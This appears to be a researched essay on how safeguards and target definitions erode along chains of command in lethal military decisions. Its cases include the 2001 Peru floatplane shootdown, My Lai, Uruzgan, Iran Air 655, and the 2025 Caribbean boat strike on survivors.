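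- 10:05: The general, who was in Lima on business, acknowledged the request for a fighter. At about this time the American pilot described the plane in English as single-engined. The relay officer went by the image on his screen and told the command post that it had two engines. Nobody corrected him.
- 10:13 to 10:17: The American pilot remarked that the flight could be legal, and suggested in English that they follow it towards Iquitos before firing. The relay officer did not understand. The pilot also told his co-pilot that the plane was flying too high for a smuggler.
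- 10:36: The relay officer called the floatplane on three VHF frequencies, one of which the Peruvian authorities had reportedly retired years earlier. Donaldson's VHF radio was off.
- 10:38: The fighter's co-pilot read out the registration number. The joint inquiry found that the tracker's crew missed it because they were busy with other conversations.
- 10:39: The relay officer told the command post that Phase I was complete and ordered warning shots.
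- 10:40: He asked for permission to shoot at the plane. The Peruvian officer in command at Pucallpa telephoned the general, who gave it. Meanwhile the American pilot advised the US officer at Pucallpa that they should follow the plane and not shoot. The two officers worked side by side or in adjacent rooms, but gave conflicting accounts of whether the advice was passed on.
- 10:41: The permission reached the relay officer, who asked twice for confirmation. The American pilot told him that the plane was not trying to escape, and he replied "What?"
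- 10:42: The pilot asked whether the fighter could cross in front of the plane to see who it was. The relay officer misunderstood and had the fighter repeat the radio calls.
- About 10:45: He sent the registration number to the command post together with a second request to shoot. According to several people, nobody there heard the number. The approval came back within seconds. When the American pilot asked whether he was sure that the plane was a "bandit", the relay officer said yes.
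- 10:46: Donaldson had now seen the fighter and switched radios. He told the Iquitos tower that the military was there and that he did not know what they wanted. The American pilot heard him and tried to tell the relay officer, who asked him to wait.
- 10:48: After a first burst that missed, the fighter hit the floatplane. The Americans shouted in English and Spanish to stop, and the relay officer called off the attack.

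The gunfire killed Veronica Bowers and her daughter. Donaldson, who had been shot in the leg, landed the plane on the river, and James Bowers and his son survived.

The Americans doubted for half an hour that the plane was smuggling, but almost everything the Peruvian commanders knew about it came through a relay officer who could not follow those doubts. The general was supposed to verify every step, but from Lima he could only rely on the command post, which relied on the relay officer. His approval was therefore not an independent check. The same problem matters for weapons under several layers of human approval.

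A visual signal might well have prevented the deaths. Donaldson called the tower as soon as he learned the fighter was there, so if it had flown past him at 10:36, he might have explained himself before anyone asked for permission to shoot. The fighter could not have stayed beside him, because its minimum speed was 130 knots and he was flying at 115, but it could have passed in front. Boswell (2019), in *A History of the Air Bridge Denial Program in Peru*, thinks Peru's slower Tucano fighter would have suited the task better. Checking the registration number might also have prevented the deaths. The tracker's relay officer was supposed to carry a list of registered aircraft, and the crews were to break off if the plane proved legitimate.

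The two inquiries disagree about the warning shots. The joint team concluded that the fighter had fired at least two bursts from behind, which passed above the floatplane unseen. The CIA Inspector General found no indication of warning shots.

This interception took about 13 minutes from the fighter's first sighting, longer than many of the earlier ones. The American crew was also more cautious than usual. In at least five earlier shootdowns, Americans had interfered, usually by urging the Peruvians to hurry.

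### Who was responsible for the safeguards?

On the Sunday after the shootdown, a US intelligence official said that the American crew had repeatedly tried to persuade the relay officer that he was moving too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Misidentified Plane Downed in Peru as Possible Drug Runner*. The agency later made a similar claim about the whole programme, saying in a statement quoted by Inter Press Service that a foreign government had run it and that the agency's own personnel "had no authority either to direct or prohibit actions by that government".

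The Peruvian general did hold the decision to fire, but the memorandum required the Americans to watch the procedure and report when it failed. They could not veto a particular shot, but Washington could withdraw the radar planes the fighters depended on, as it had in effect done in 1994. The Americans had also sometimes exceeded their role. In the first shootdown, an American pilot said "shoot him down", and the relay officer repeated this to the fighter without any approval from the ground.

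The programme in Peru ended after the missionaries' deaths, though the United States later resumed a similar one with Colombia. The Justice Department declined to prosecute any CIA officers in 2005. Five years later, according to Salon's *CIA releases report on 2001 plane shootdown over Peru* (2010), the agency's director announced administrative punishments for 16 current and retired officers. Reason reported that one of them said his punishment was a letter of reprimand that would be removed from his file after a year. After the shootdown, Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, asked several times who at the CIA had approved the change in procedures. The CIA Inspector General found no evidence that anyone answered her, and concluded that nobody involved in the change had the authority to make it.

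## Why does the definition of a target widen on its way to the shooter?

In Peru, officers rewrote a procedure until one of its steps was gone. The group of people whom troops may shoot can also grow without any change to the written rules. A rule may be so vague that each level of command has to decide for itself what the rule covers. Or a commander may give orders aloud and leave subordinates to fill the gaps from tone, context and what they think the commander wants.

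### How troops filled in "hostile intent"

The American definition of hostile intent depends on the word "imminent", which the standing rules explained only as not necessarily meaning immediate. *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016), by Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, criticises this wording for giving troops so little guidance that judgements of hostile intent depend heavily on who makes them, and for setting no limit on how far off the threat may be. The clinic found the American test broader than both earlier US rules and NATO's.

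Commanders then had to turn the definition into something a private could use. Trent Reedy, who served in Afghanistan as an engineer with the Iowa National Guard, describes his pocket card in the Washington Examiner's *Rules of engagement; or, ROE vs. Wait* (2026). The card repeated the definition and added a test. Soldiers were to ask whether the threat, if they did not stop it now, would hurt them or their unit before they could get help. When help was an hour away, the test could cover a threat most people would not call imminent. The card also listed four steps (shout, show a weapon, shove, shoot), but soldiers could skip steps if time did not allow. Reedy had no briefing on these rules and could not tell how much time an armed, frowning man at the roadside would leave him.

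His unit added smiling and waving as a new first step, before the other four. A man who waved back had taken a hand off his rifle. So soldiers who have to complete a vague rule do not always loosen it.

Nobody can see intent, so troops looked for signs of it. *When Looks Could Kill* (Gaston, 2017) describes civilians in Afghanistan whom foreign troops shot for coming too close to a convoy, running away during a night raid or digging irrigation ditches. Each of these behaviors had some connection with real attacks. Insurgents did bury bombs beside roads, for example. But far more people show such a sign than pose the threat. If two of every hundred people digging near a road are burying a bomb, digging is a useful reason to look more closely, but a soldier who treats it as hostile intent will shoot 49 farmers for every bomber. Labels can widen a target in the same way, as "military-aged males"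 did before an American air strike in Uruzgan in 2010.

Senior officers as well as frightened privates could stretch the term. A former senior US commander who led training in Afghanistan told interviewers that a woman who shone a light on troops breaking into her home at night had shown hostile intent, because she was illuminating them for the enemy. In Helmand, a British journalist saw American soldiers shoot a man who was crossing a river with a yellow jerry can, a container that bomb-makers often used. The man had no weapon or bomb parts. According to the journalist, the soldiers then asked for permission to shoot whoever came to fetch the body, but did not get it. Their request meant that someone else had to consider whether the definition of a target extended that far.

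Other armies in the same war had narrower rules than the Americans, according to Gaston's comparison of American practice with that of France, Germany and Britain. Most European states base a soldier's right of self-defence on domestic law, which rarely allows force against ambiguous or indirect threats. Their soldiers could use force more widely only if the rules of engagement separately allowed it against hostile acts or hostile intent, and policy or tactical restrictions often withheld that permission. Many also held back because they feared prosecution at home. A French commander described a shepherd who watches a convoy leave its base and talks on his phone, "clearly" reporting its position. The commander called this a hostile act but would not have ordered anyone to shoot, and thought that many other forces would have fired.

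National law left some questions open. A British soldier who had served in a part of Iraq with 50 roadside bombs a week said that troops could fire at once on someone watching them with a phone if they knew "without a doubt" that he was about to set off a bomb. That requires much stronger evidence than seeing a man with a phone, but a tired patrol could easily fail to pass on the distinction when handing over to the next one.

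### Civilian deaths and the soldiers' reply

The Harvard study draws on published documents and dozens of interviews with serving and former military personnel and other experts. Its main figure comes from the UN mission in Afghanistan. From 2008 to 2013, pro-government forces killed 2,050 civilians in air strikes, search operations such as night raids, and "escalation of force" incidents, in which troops at a checkpoint or in a convoy react to someone who seems threatening. This was about 70 percent of all civilian deaths those forces caused.

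All these operations often involve judgements about hostile intent, but the UN sorted the deaths by type of operation, not by the reason for firing. Air strikes account for 1,513 of the 2,050 deaths, and some of those strikes were planned attacks unrelated to self-defence. Checkpoint and convoy incidents, where a soldier's reading of a stranger's behaviour matters most directly, account for 205. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic acknowledges that nobody has published a count of deaths from mistaken judgements of hostile intent.

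Deaths in these operations fell from 593 in 2008 to 186 in 2013, although the definition of hostile intent did not change. Senior commanders issued a series of tactical directives telling troops how to apply the rules to air strikes, night raids and checkpoints, which probably explains part of the fall. The withdrawal of foreign troops probably explains another part. If the directives did help, a commander can narrow a vague standard in practice without changing its wording. But directives apply to one conflict, and the next force starts again with the broad definition.

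Gaston's study is based on more than 75 interviews with soldiers, military lawyers and observers. One investigator said the way US troops in particular used self-defence and hostile intent was "one of the main drivers" of civilian casualties in 2011 and 2012. The US Army's centre for lessons learned found that the vast majority of civilian casualties in Afghanistan happened in self-defence situations, and a Defense Department study listed mistaken perceptions of hostile intent among the leading causes. The military's findings carry more weight than the interviews because the military presumably had better records, but the Department has released only parts of its studies. Gaston and the Harvard clinic agree, but they are not fully independent sources, since Gaston's earlier interviews came from a project that the clinic led.

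Many soldiers reply that a stricter test would get them killed. A British soldier told Gaston that it meant "a much higher risk of guys going home in bodybags", and another complained of fighting with one hand tied. Strict rules can also lead to civilian deaths. In the Central African Republic, according to a human rights investigator, armed gangs knew that French troops could do very little under their rules, and taunted the troops by throwing pieces of victims' flesh at them. The soldiers' reply is plausible, but neither study counts the soldiers or civilians who died because someone held fire, so the size of the trade-off is unknown.

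Laguna (2015), in *To be Judged by Twelve or Carried by Six?*, argues that since the rules tell soldiers to act on their own perception of intent, courts should ask only whether they acted in good faith, not whether a reasonable person would have agreed. He counts at least 28 service members convicted of homicide for using defensive force in Iraq and Afghanistan and 15 acquitted. His argument draws on his experience as a Marine infantryman. In 2005 a bomb destroyed the vehicle ahead of his in Haditha, Iraq, and he prepared to throw a grenade into an underpass where the bomber might be hiding. His team leader caught his arm and told him to remember 19 November, when another squad in their battalion had counterattacked after a similar bomb and 24 Iraqi civilians died.

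This argument is about punishment, and an army could accept it while still tightening the definition that soldiers learn before they fire. But while the definition is this loose, a pure good-faith test would leave the shooter's own word as almost the only evidence of whether the condition had been met. In the grenade story, though, a few spoken words narrowed what a Marine thought he could do, faster than a new card would have.

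### My Lai: what each officer said

Spoken orders can widen the definition of a target just as quickly. On 16 March 1968, American soldiers of Charlie Company landed by helicopter at the Vietnamese hamlet of My Lai, met no resistance, and killed most of the people they found there. The US Army's inquiry under Lieutenant General William Peers heard about 400 witnesses and reported in March 1970 that the company had killed at least 175 people and perhaps more than 400. It could confirm only three or four of them as Viet Cong.

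The company belonged to Task Force Barker, a unit roughly the size of a battalion. Its officers gave their orders aloud the day before, and the inquiry had to reconstruct them from witnesses' accounts.

| Officer | What he told his subordinates | What he left open, or how they took it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lieutenant Colonel Frank Barker, task force | An enemy battalion is in the area, and the civilians will have left for market by seven. Burn the houses, kill the livestock, destroy the food. | No instructions for civilians who had stayed |
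| Captain Ernest Medina, company | Anyone still there is Viet Cong or a sympathiser. This is a chance to get even for the company's losses. | Many soldiers heard an order to kill everyone; others remembered no such order |
| Lieutenant William Calley, first platoon | Kill the villagers whom the platoon is holding. | Some obeyed, and several refused |

Barker predicted that the civilians would be gone. The inquiry found no good evidence that he told anyone to kill them. Medina turned his prediction into a definition of the enemy as everyone who remained. Neither man said what to do if civilians were still there, and the soldiers found women, children and old men, some of them at breakfast. The inquiry concluded that Medina had implicitly directed his men to kill anyone they found.

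Medina denied ordering his men to kill women and children. At Calley's court-martial, he testified that a soldier had asked whether they should, and that he had said no and told the men to use common sense. Calley testified that Medina had ordered them to kill everyone and had repeated the order by radio. Both men had strong reasons to testify as they did, and the soldiers who blamed their officers also had strong reasons to do so. Barker and Lieutenant Stephen Brooks, whose second platoon also killed villagers, had died in Vietnam before the inquiry began, so nobody could question them.

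The last step in the chain is clearer. A soldier, Dennis Conti, testified at the trial that Calley had left him and another man, Paul Meadlo, with a group of villagers and told them to "take care of" them. The two soldiers understood this as an order to stand guard. Calley came back some minutes later and asked why they had not done it. When they said they were watching the villagers, he told them he wanted the villagers killed. The soldiers had taken the euphemism to mean something more restrained than Calley intended, and his correction removed any doubt. Almost thirty years later, the Peruvian relay officer who asked what "neutralize" meant never got such a clear answer.

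Medina's choice of words is only part of the explanation. In another hamlet that morning, a platoon of Bravo Company killed dozens of civilians. Bravo Company had its own captain, who had attended the same briefing by Barker as Medina. This suggests that the false prediction, or something else in the task force's orders, had already begun to widen the definition of a target before Medina spoke.

A court-martial convicted Calley of murdering at least 22 people, and another acquitted Medina. An appeal court held that even a direct order from Medina would not have excused Calley, because anyone of ordinary sense would have known that killing unresisting captives was unlawful.

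### The strike on survivors in September 2025

On 2 September 2025, US forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean carrying 11 people, whom the administration accused of smuggling drugs for the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. The first strike killed nine people, and later strikes killed the two survivors. It was the first attack in a campaign that had killed at least 240 people in more than 70 strikes by late October 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US military says 5 killed by strike on alleged drug boat* (2026).

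The category of permitted targets had already grown at the top of the chain of command. Savage, Barnes and colleagues report in *Hegseth ordered a lethal attack but not the killing of survivors* that President Trump "determined" that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels and that the boats' crews were combatants, and that a secret Justice Department memo accepted this. The determination treats suspected smugglers much like members of a declared hostile force. Lawfare finds it exceptional that the administration treats what would generally count as violent crime as hostile acts amounting to an armed attack. A broad range of legal experts reject the whole theory. Killing the survivors raises a separate question, because the laws of war protect shipwrecked fighters even in a real war.

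Officials agree on much of the sequence. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth authorised the attack, and Admiral Frank Bradley, then head of the Joint Special Operations Command, ran it from North Carolina. Hegseth watched the first strike live, went to another meeting, and said he learned of the second a couple of hours later (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The White House confirmed in December 2025 that Bradley had ordered the second strike (Bloomberg Government, *White House Backs Hegseth and Confirms Second Boat Strike*, 2025). The Pentagon knew there were survivors, according to two sources cited in *Pentagon knew boat attack left survivors but still launched follow-up strike* (Mascaro, 2025).

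In the roughly 45 minutes before the second strike, Bradley asked his senior legal adviser whether he could lawfully attack again, according to *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (Turse, 2025). A lawmaker who attended a classified briefing said that, by Bradley's account, the lawyer considered a second strike lawful and nobody in the room objected. The lawyer has not publicly given her own account.

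Accounts differ on what Hegseth ordered. A Washington Post report, reprinted in the Daily Herald as *Hegseth order on first Caribbean boat strike, officials say*, cited two people with direct knowledge of the operation who described a spoken directive before the attack. One of them said, "The order was to kill everybody." Two sources said Bradley ordered the second strike to carry out that directive. The Pentagon's spokesman called the story completely false.

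Savage and colleagues heard a different account from five officials, who spoke separately. They said Hegseth had ordered a strike that would kill the people on board and destroy the boat and its cargo, but had not addressed what to do if the first missile did not do all of this. Two officials, both supporters of the campaign, said that the written order did not mention survivors and that Hegseth added nothing to it aloud when he briefed the commanders. Their account does not rule out a remark at another time, and the Post did not establish when Hegseth gave the alleged order.

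Bradley told lawmakers on 4 December that he had received no order to give no quarter or to "kill them all", according to Senator Tom Cotton. The Associated Press article *Admiral tells lawmakers there was no ‘kill them all’ order* quotes Cotton describing the order as "written down in great detail". Representative Adam Smith, a Democrat, gave a blunter summary after the classified briefings, PBS reported: "Destroy the drugs, kill the 11 people on the boat."

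These versions differ less than the political dispute over them suggests. An officer who treats an order to kill 11 named or listed people on a boat as a task to complete will see two survivors as people left to kill, even though it is not an order to kill the shipwrecked. Whether the order covered them depends on an exception for the shipwrecked, which nobody reports seeing in its text. The Pentagon's law of war manual gives an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of one that troops must refuse, so a commander should read that exception into any order that does not mention it.

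A source told ABC News (2025) that the Pentagon had also drawn up a separate plan for survivors before the campaign. Under that plan, US forces would try to rescue survivors who were shipwrecked and out of the fight, but could attack them again if they communicated with other cartel members or seemed to take hostile action. If this plan existed, what the written order left out matters less, and the dispute is over whether the two men met the plan's conditions for another attack. One official told Savage and colleagues that the military had intercepted a radio message from a survivor. But two people familiar with the classified video said it showed the men shirtless, without weapons or communications equipment, according to TRT World's *Secret US strike footage shows suspected drug boat survivors killed*. The Post's sources recalled Bradley arguing only that the men could in theory call for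 help.

Officials have given several reasons for the second strike:

- The wreck was a hazard to shipping. The Post reported that Bradley's command gave this reason to the White House, and that lawmakers heard a similar one in closed briefings.
- The survivors might summon other traffickers to collect them and the cargo.
- The cocaine kept the wreck afloat, so that someone might recover it.
- The drugs had survived, and the men had not surrendered, were not visibly injured and were on the approved target list. Bradley told lawmakers this, according to NBC's account in The Independent.
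- The strike was an act of self-defence that ensured the destruction of the boat, as the White House put it.

Some of these fit together. A commander could want to destroy cocaine and also believe that the men beside it were lawful targets. But even if the boat was the target, the law required Bradley to consider the men clinging to it. The point about surrender is also weak, because people left helpless by shipwreck are protected whether or not they surrender. The survivors waved, but an official familiar with Bradley's thinking told Turse that Bradley did not see this as a "two-arm surrender".

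### Misreading or intention?

Calling such an event a misunderstanding implies that the superior meant something lawful and the subordinate honestly took it to mean something else. But the superior may have wanted the unlawful result, and the subordinate may have understood that correctly. A superior may also deliberately choose vague words so that subordinates draw the intended conclusion and nobody can later quote the order. Just Security's *Unlawful Orders and Killing Shipwrecked Boat Strike Survivors* analyses Hegseth's reported order and Bradley's separately, which is sensible because Bradley could have given an unlawful order whether or not he had received one.

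The best evidence dates from before the shooting, such as a written order, a recording of a briefing or a lawyer's notes. The next best is what several listeners independently understood. If people who attended the same briefing remember it differently, the order was probably ambiguous. If most of them heard permission to kill everyone, the speaker probably conveyed it, whatever the exact words. Accounts from witnesses who could face charges need more caution, because subordinates benefit from saying they followed orders and superiors from saying they were misunderstood.

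How people acted when the facts contradicted the order's assumptions also matters. A soldier who believed that only the enemy remained in My Lai had reason to stop on meeting the first family. A subordinate in doubt can ask, and an innocent superior has good reason to answer clearly. A superior whose order has gone badly wrong would then be expected to investigate and correct it. Barker instead reported a successful operation with 128 enemy dead, though his task force had captured only three weapons. His report suggests concealment more than surprise, but it does not by itself prove that he wanted the killings beforehand.

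By these tests, honest misreading explains little of what happened at My Lai after the first few minutes. It is also a poor explanation of the Caribbean case. Bradley knew that there were survivors and had time to seek legal advice, but no published account describes him asking Hegseth what the order required. Hegseth later said that he would have made the same decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Defends Killing of Survivors in Caribbean Strike* (2025). He would be unlikely to say that if he thought Bradley had misread his order. But he may only have been showing loyalty to a subordinate, so his statement does not show that he wanted the survivors dead when he gave the order. Trump said that he would not have wanted a second strike. On the public evidence, Bradley most likely understood the aims of the order correctly and judged that the law let him pursue them against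 two shipwrecked men. Most outside experts who have commented think that judgement was wrong.

The Post reported that protocols were later changed to put more emphasis on rescuing survivors, although it was unclear who had ordered the change or exactly when. After a strike on 16 October 2025, US forces picked up two survivors and sent them home to Colombia and Ecuador. In the summer of 2026, the military paused the campaign and then revised its guidance to improve positive identification of the boats, according to an inspector general's report quoted in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s Goons Make Admission About His Big Crusade*.

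The government is still withholding most of the documents that could settle the matter. In December 2025 it was refusing to give Congress the written order. In July 2026 the Pentagon told a court that the full strike videos were classified (Berg, *DOD Says Boat Strike Videos Sought By NYT Are Classified*, 2026). The legal memo is also secret, though a federal judge found in September that the Pentagon had treated it as its "effective law and policy" for the strikes, according to the ACLU, one of the groups suing for its release (*Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale*, 2026). In November the judge was still considering whether presidential privilege protects the memo (CBS News, *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege*).

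The Pentagon's inspector general plans to examine how the military chose and attacked its targets, including the commander's intent, but not whether the strikes were legal. In the same month, the House voted 211 to 204 to send articles of impeachment against Hegseth to committee, which effectively ended the attempt, according to NPR's *House votes to effectively end the impeachment effort against Pete Hegseth* (2026). Democrats take control of the House in January 2027 and have promised investigations, in which they could demand the written order and any recording of Bradley's conference call.

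## What happens when a condition depends on reports from other units?

A condition can keep its wording and meaning all the way down to the person who decides whether to fire and still protect nobody, because that person often cannot see the target and relies on others' reports. If the reports are wrong, a commander can apply the right rule to a situation that does not exist, as the Peruvian general did when he approved, by telephone from Lima, the shooting of the missionaries' plane.

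Two American cases show in detail how this happens. In the first, a transcript preserves almost everything a drone crew said while watching three vehicles in Afghanistan. In the second, a warship's tapes recorded what its radar detected, which differed from what the crew were telling their captain.

### How a convoy became a threat

A US Special Forces team and 30 Afghan soldiers and police landed near the village of Khod in Uruzgan province at three in the morning on 21 February 2010 to look for a Taliban explosives factory. The village was deserted, and insurgents were told in intercepted radio calls to prepare for an attack. The crew of an American gunship saw three vehicles a few miles to the north, driving towards the village. To attack the vehicles in self-defence, the team had to be reasonably certain that the people in them showed hostile intent.

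The team's commander could not see the vehicles, so he relied on reports relayed through other people. A Predator drone filmed the vehicles. Its pilot, camera operator and intelligence coordinator watched the video in Nevada, while video analysts in Florida watched the same feed and sent the crew their assessments. The pilot radioed reports to an air controller in Afghanistan, who was with the commander and passed them on to him. The helicopters that carried out the attack arrived only at the end.

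In *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, Holder (2021) traces how these reports change through the transcript. Three subjects mattered most for whether the team could attack.

| Subject | Earlier report or observation | Later version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Children | 05:37: analysts report at least one child near a vehicle | 07:38: the pilot reports "two possible children", then "potential adolescents" |
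| Weapons | 05:12: the pilot cannot identify any | About 06:30: the crew and the analysts report two |
| Direction | About 06:20: the vehicles turn away from the troops | 06:40: they are following a ridge; 07:08: they may be going round to attack from the side |

The crew disputed the first report of a child as soon as it arrived. The pilot asked why the analyst had not said "possible child", and complained that the analysts were quick to report children but not rifles. Two hours later he added "possible" himself, although he had no authority to change the analysts' assessments. The controller asked whether he meant teenagers or toddlers. The camera operator guessed about twelve, the pilot settled on "early teens", and the analysts agreed to "adolescents". The controller said he would tell the commander, and added that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

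That conversation took about two minutes, and nothing on the ground changed during it. No single step was an outright lie, since a twelve-year-old is arguably an adolescent. A report of children should have made people ask why an attacking force would bring them along, but by the end the question was whether these children were old enough to fight.

The crew could not see weapons but still believed the passengers were insurgents. When the pilot thought a man might be holding something across his chest, he explained that such men wrapped things in their clothes so that nobody could identify what they were carrying. The crew had come to treat the lack of a visible weapon as a sign that someone was hiding one. When the passengers got out to pray, the crew and the analysts both identified rifles, but there were none.

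After the prayers, the vehicles drove away from the troops. The controller thought they were either trying to flank the team or avoiding contact, and the pilot said he could not yet tell which. Neither mentioned that the people in the vehicles might be civilians. By the time of the attack, the uncertainty was gone, and the commander believed that insurgents were carrying out a flanking manoeuvre, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010).

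Two helicopters destroyed the vehicles at about 08:45, some 12 kilometres from the team, although Holder also gives a figure of 21. The helicopter crew stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothes, which suggested women and children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths*. The passengers were Hazaras, a minority that the Taliban had persecuted, and were travelling together in the dark for safety. Village elders counted 23 dead, while American investigators counted 15 or 16. The military publicly reported up to 23 killed and 12 injured.

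Major General Timothy McHale, who led the inquiry, blamed the drone crew for inaccurate reporting and for ignoring or playing down signs that the convoy was harmless. He also blamed two command posts for failing to analyse the reports for the commander. They then took 12 hours to report the likely civilian casualties. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the coalition forces, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more.

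McHale found no breach of the law or the rules of engagement, though he thought the strike went against the intention of McChrystal's directive on limiting civilian deaths. He also found that people had misused the term "positive identification". Under the rules, it meant reasonable certainty that a target was lawful, but on the radio it usually meant only that someone had spotted a weapon. The crew was also wrong about the weapons.

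### Were they testing the condition or trying to meet it?

Holder thinks bad reporting was only part of the problem. At 04:55, before the drone arrived, the controller had already called the vehicles "bad" and said, "we're gonna have to work on trying to get enough to engage." In Holder's reading, the participants had decided they wanted a strike and spent the next four hours putting together the evidence the rules required, which was evidence of weapons, males of fighting age and movements that looked like preparation for an attack. He does not accuse them of knowing that the passengers were civilians. He argues that the rules required them to find certain things, but not to find out who was in the vehicles.

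The loose definition of "imminent" helped the crew. As long as the convoy might still turn round, they could describe it as flanking the team, no matter how far it drove in the other direction.

The order of events supports Holder. The controller first planned to have the gunship fire between the vehicles and the troops, which would have blocked the road without killing anyone. He put this off when the gunship's crew suggested using the drone to look for weapons. "We would really like to take out those trucks", he explained. From then on, the drone crew's task was to find evidence for a lethal strike.

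There is also evidence against Holder's view. The intercepted calls gave the team a real reason to expect an attack. The crew admitted at first that they could see no weapons, and the final decision to strike seems to have surprised them. The commander waited more than three hours, which is a long time for someone looking for an excuse to strike. Ordinary confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs, would explain much of the transcript even if the crew had no special concern for the rules. If Holder is right, though, adding another requirement would mostly give the crew another thing to find, and assigning someone to look for signs that the passengers were civilians would help more.

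Holder concedes that he has only one case, because no other live drone operation had a public record this detailed. The transcript includes people outside the drone crew only when they were talking to the crew by radio, so it does not record what the controller told the commander beside him. McHale criticised the pilot for altering the analysts' assessment, but the controller turned the discussion to the children's age, and McHale's report called the controller "the most mature voice on the radio".

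### Iran Air 655: what the admiral knew when he agreed

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the next seven minutes from the ship's tapes and from testimony. The times are in GMT, and some are approximate:

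- 06:47: The ship's radar detects the airliner 47 nautical miles away.
- 06:49: The crew begin to send radio warnings.
- 06:50: The officer who identifies aircraft reports a possible F-14, a fighter that Iran had recently moved to Bandar Abbas.
- 06:51: The ship tells Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the task force commander, that it intends to fire on an F-14 at 20 miles unless it turns away. Less agrees, but tells the ship to warn the aircraft first.
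- 06:51: Someone in the control room jumps up and says that it may be a commercial flight. Captain William Rogers raises his hand to acknowledge this.
- 06:52: The plane reaches 20 miles, but Rogers holds fire.
- 06:53 to 06:54: The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who kept the captain's team informed about the plane, reports that it is descending. It is climbing past 12,000 feet.
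- 06:54: Rogers fires two missiles, which hit the plane at 13,500 feet, eight miles from the ship. All 290 people on board die.

Admiral Less therefore gave his permission after the false report of an F-14, but before anyone had falsely reported to him or Rogers that the aircraft was diving at the ship. He agreed to an attack on what had been reported as a fighter flying towards the ship.

The first error came from a reading of the plane's transponder, a device that answers radar signals with a code. Military aircraft use a type of code called Mode II, while both civilian and military aircraft can use Mode III. The operator selected the airliner as it took off, but his equipment kept receiving signals from the distance of Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the plane flew on. It probably picked up a Mode II code from a military aircraft on the ground. The ship's main system recorded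 only a Mode III code from the airliner throughout the flight.

Less had no usable live data link to the ship, so he could not check what its crew told him. His approval added one condition, the warning, but no new evidence about the plane. Similarly, when the ship received permission to fire on the gunboats a few minutes earlier, Less did not know that the *Vincennes* had entered Iranian territorial waters, according to Cox (2018) in *The Fog of War*.

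The crew warned the aircraft, which met the condition as Less had worded it. Cox counts seven warnings on the military distress frequency and three on the international one, but none on the frequencies that air traffic controllers used. The inquiry thought the airliner's pilot was probably too busy after take-off to listen to the distress frequency. It also found that the Navy's standard warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for. The warnings probably never reached the pilot, and the crew took his silence as a sign of hostility.

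### Why did the crew think the plane was descending?

The Navy sent a psychiatrist and a physiologist to help explain how witnesses could remember a descent that the tapes ruled out. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the coordinator was sure an F-14 was attacking and, under stress, unconsciously changed the data to fit. He testified that he took every opening on the crowded internal circuit to remind his superiors of the plane, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. The inquiry also considered simpler explanations. He may have read out only the range, which others took for the altitude, or he may have mixed up the two figures on his display.

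Cox blames a mix-up of track numbers, the labels the ship's computers gave to aircraft. The airliner began as track 4474 and became 4131, and the computers gave the old number to an American jet descending over the Gulf of Oman. In this account, Rogers asked about 4474 and got an accurate report on the jet instead of the airliner. The inquiry found that no such mix-up had taken place. Its timeline lists another aircraft as 4474, 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots the crew later reported for the airliner. But the coordinator remembered calling out an altitude with each mile the plane came closer, and those ranges were the airliner's. A mix-up of numbers does not easily explain that series of reports, though it might explain a single wrong one.

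The large screens Rogers used could not show the aircraft's altitude, but the officer who advised him on air threats could have checked it on the display in front of him. The officer said he had trusted people he had worked with and had no reason to doubt them. Several others also remembered a descent, but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they may not have reached that belief independently.

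Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crowe thought the crew would probably have treated the plane the same way without the F-14 label, because it was still an unidentified aircraft approaching from a military airfield during a battle and not answering. He also doubted that the reports of a descent had settled the matter in the few seconds left. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last of those reports "may have been pivotal". The inquiry concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's own data.

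Events on the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, count against Crowe's view. Its captain, David Carlson, had also heard that the plane was an F-14, but decided it was no threat. According to Cox, Carlson concluded from its steady climb and lack of radar emissions that it was an airliner. He did not tell the *Vincennes*, because he assumed that the more advanced ship had a better picture. The official inquiry records only that Carlson considered the plane harmless, but it adds that two of his crew thought it was carrying pilgrims to Mecca and remembered telling a senior watch officer, who did not recall hearing it. Carlson's job was easier, since he was not in a gunfight and the plane was not flying at his ship, but the captain of the *Vincennes* never heard that people on another American ship had judged the plane correctly.

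The false information continued to pass up the chain of command after the attack. Later that day, the ship's written report described a plane descending at 7,800 feet and transmitting the military code. According to the inquiry, the airliner passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit it, as it fell towards the sea. A superior who had only that report, and not the tapes that contradicted it, would have concluded that Rogers had faced a diving fighter.

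### Warnings that never reached the decision

In other cases, someone had correct information that would have ruled out an attack, but it did not affect the decision to fire. On 1 April 2024, Israeli drones struck three cars in Gaza belonging to World Central Kitchen, an American food charity, and killed seven aid workers. The charity had coordinated the convoy's movements with the Israeli military in advance. The military's inquiry found that the people who approved the strikes believed they were attacking Hamas gunmen. Soldiers had reported a gunman on one of the aid trucks, and a commander wrongly assumed that gunmen were in the cars that later left a warehouse. The forces did not recognise the cars as the charity's.

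The military therefore had notice of the convoy, but the exception for aid workers did not protect these cars. Israeli officials told reporters that some officers overseeing the strike had not read messages saying that the workers would leave in cars. Even when a notice is sent, officers may not connect it with the vehicles they see on a screen. The inquiry also found that the attack broke standard procedures, so the missed messages were not the only failure. The military dismissed two officers.

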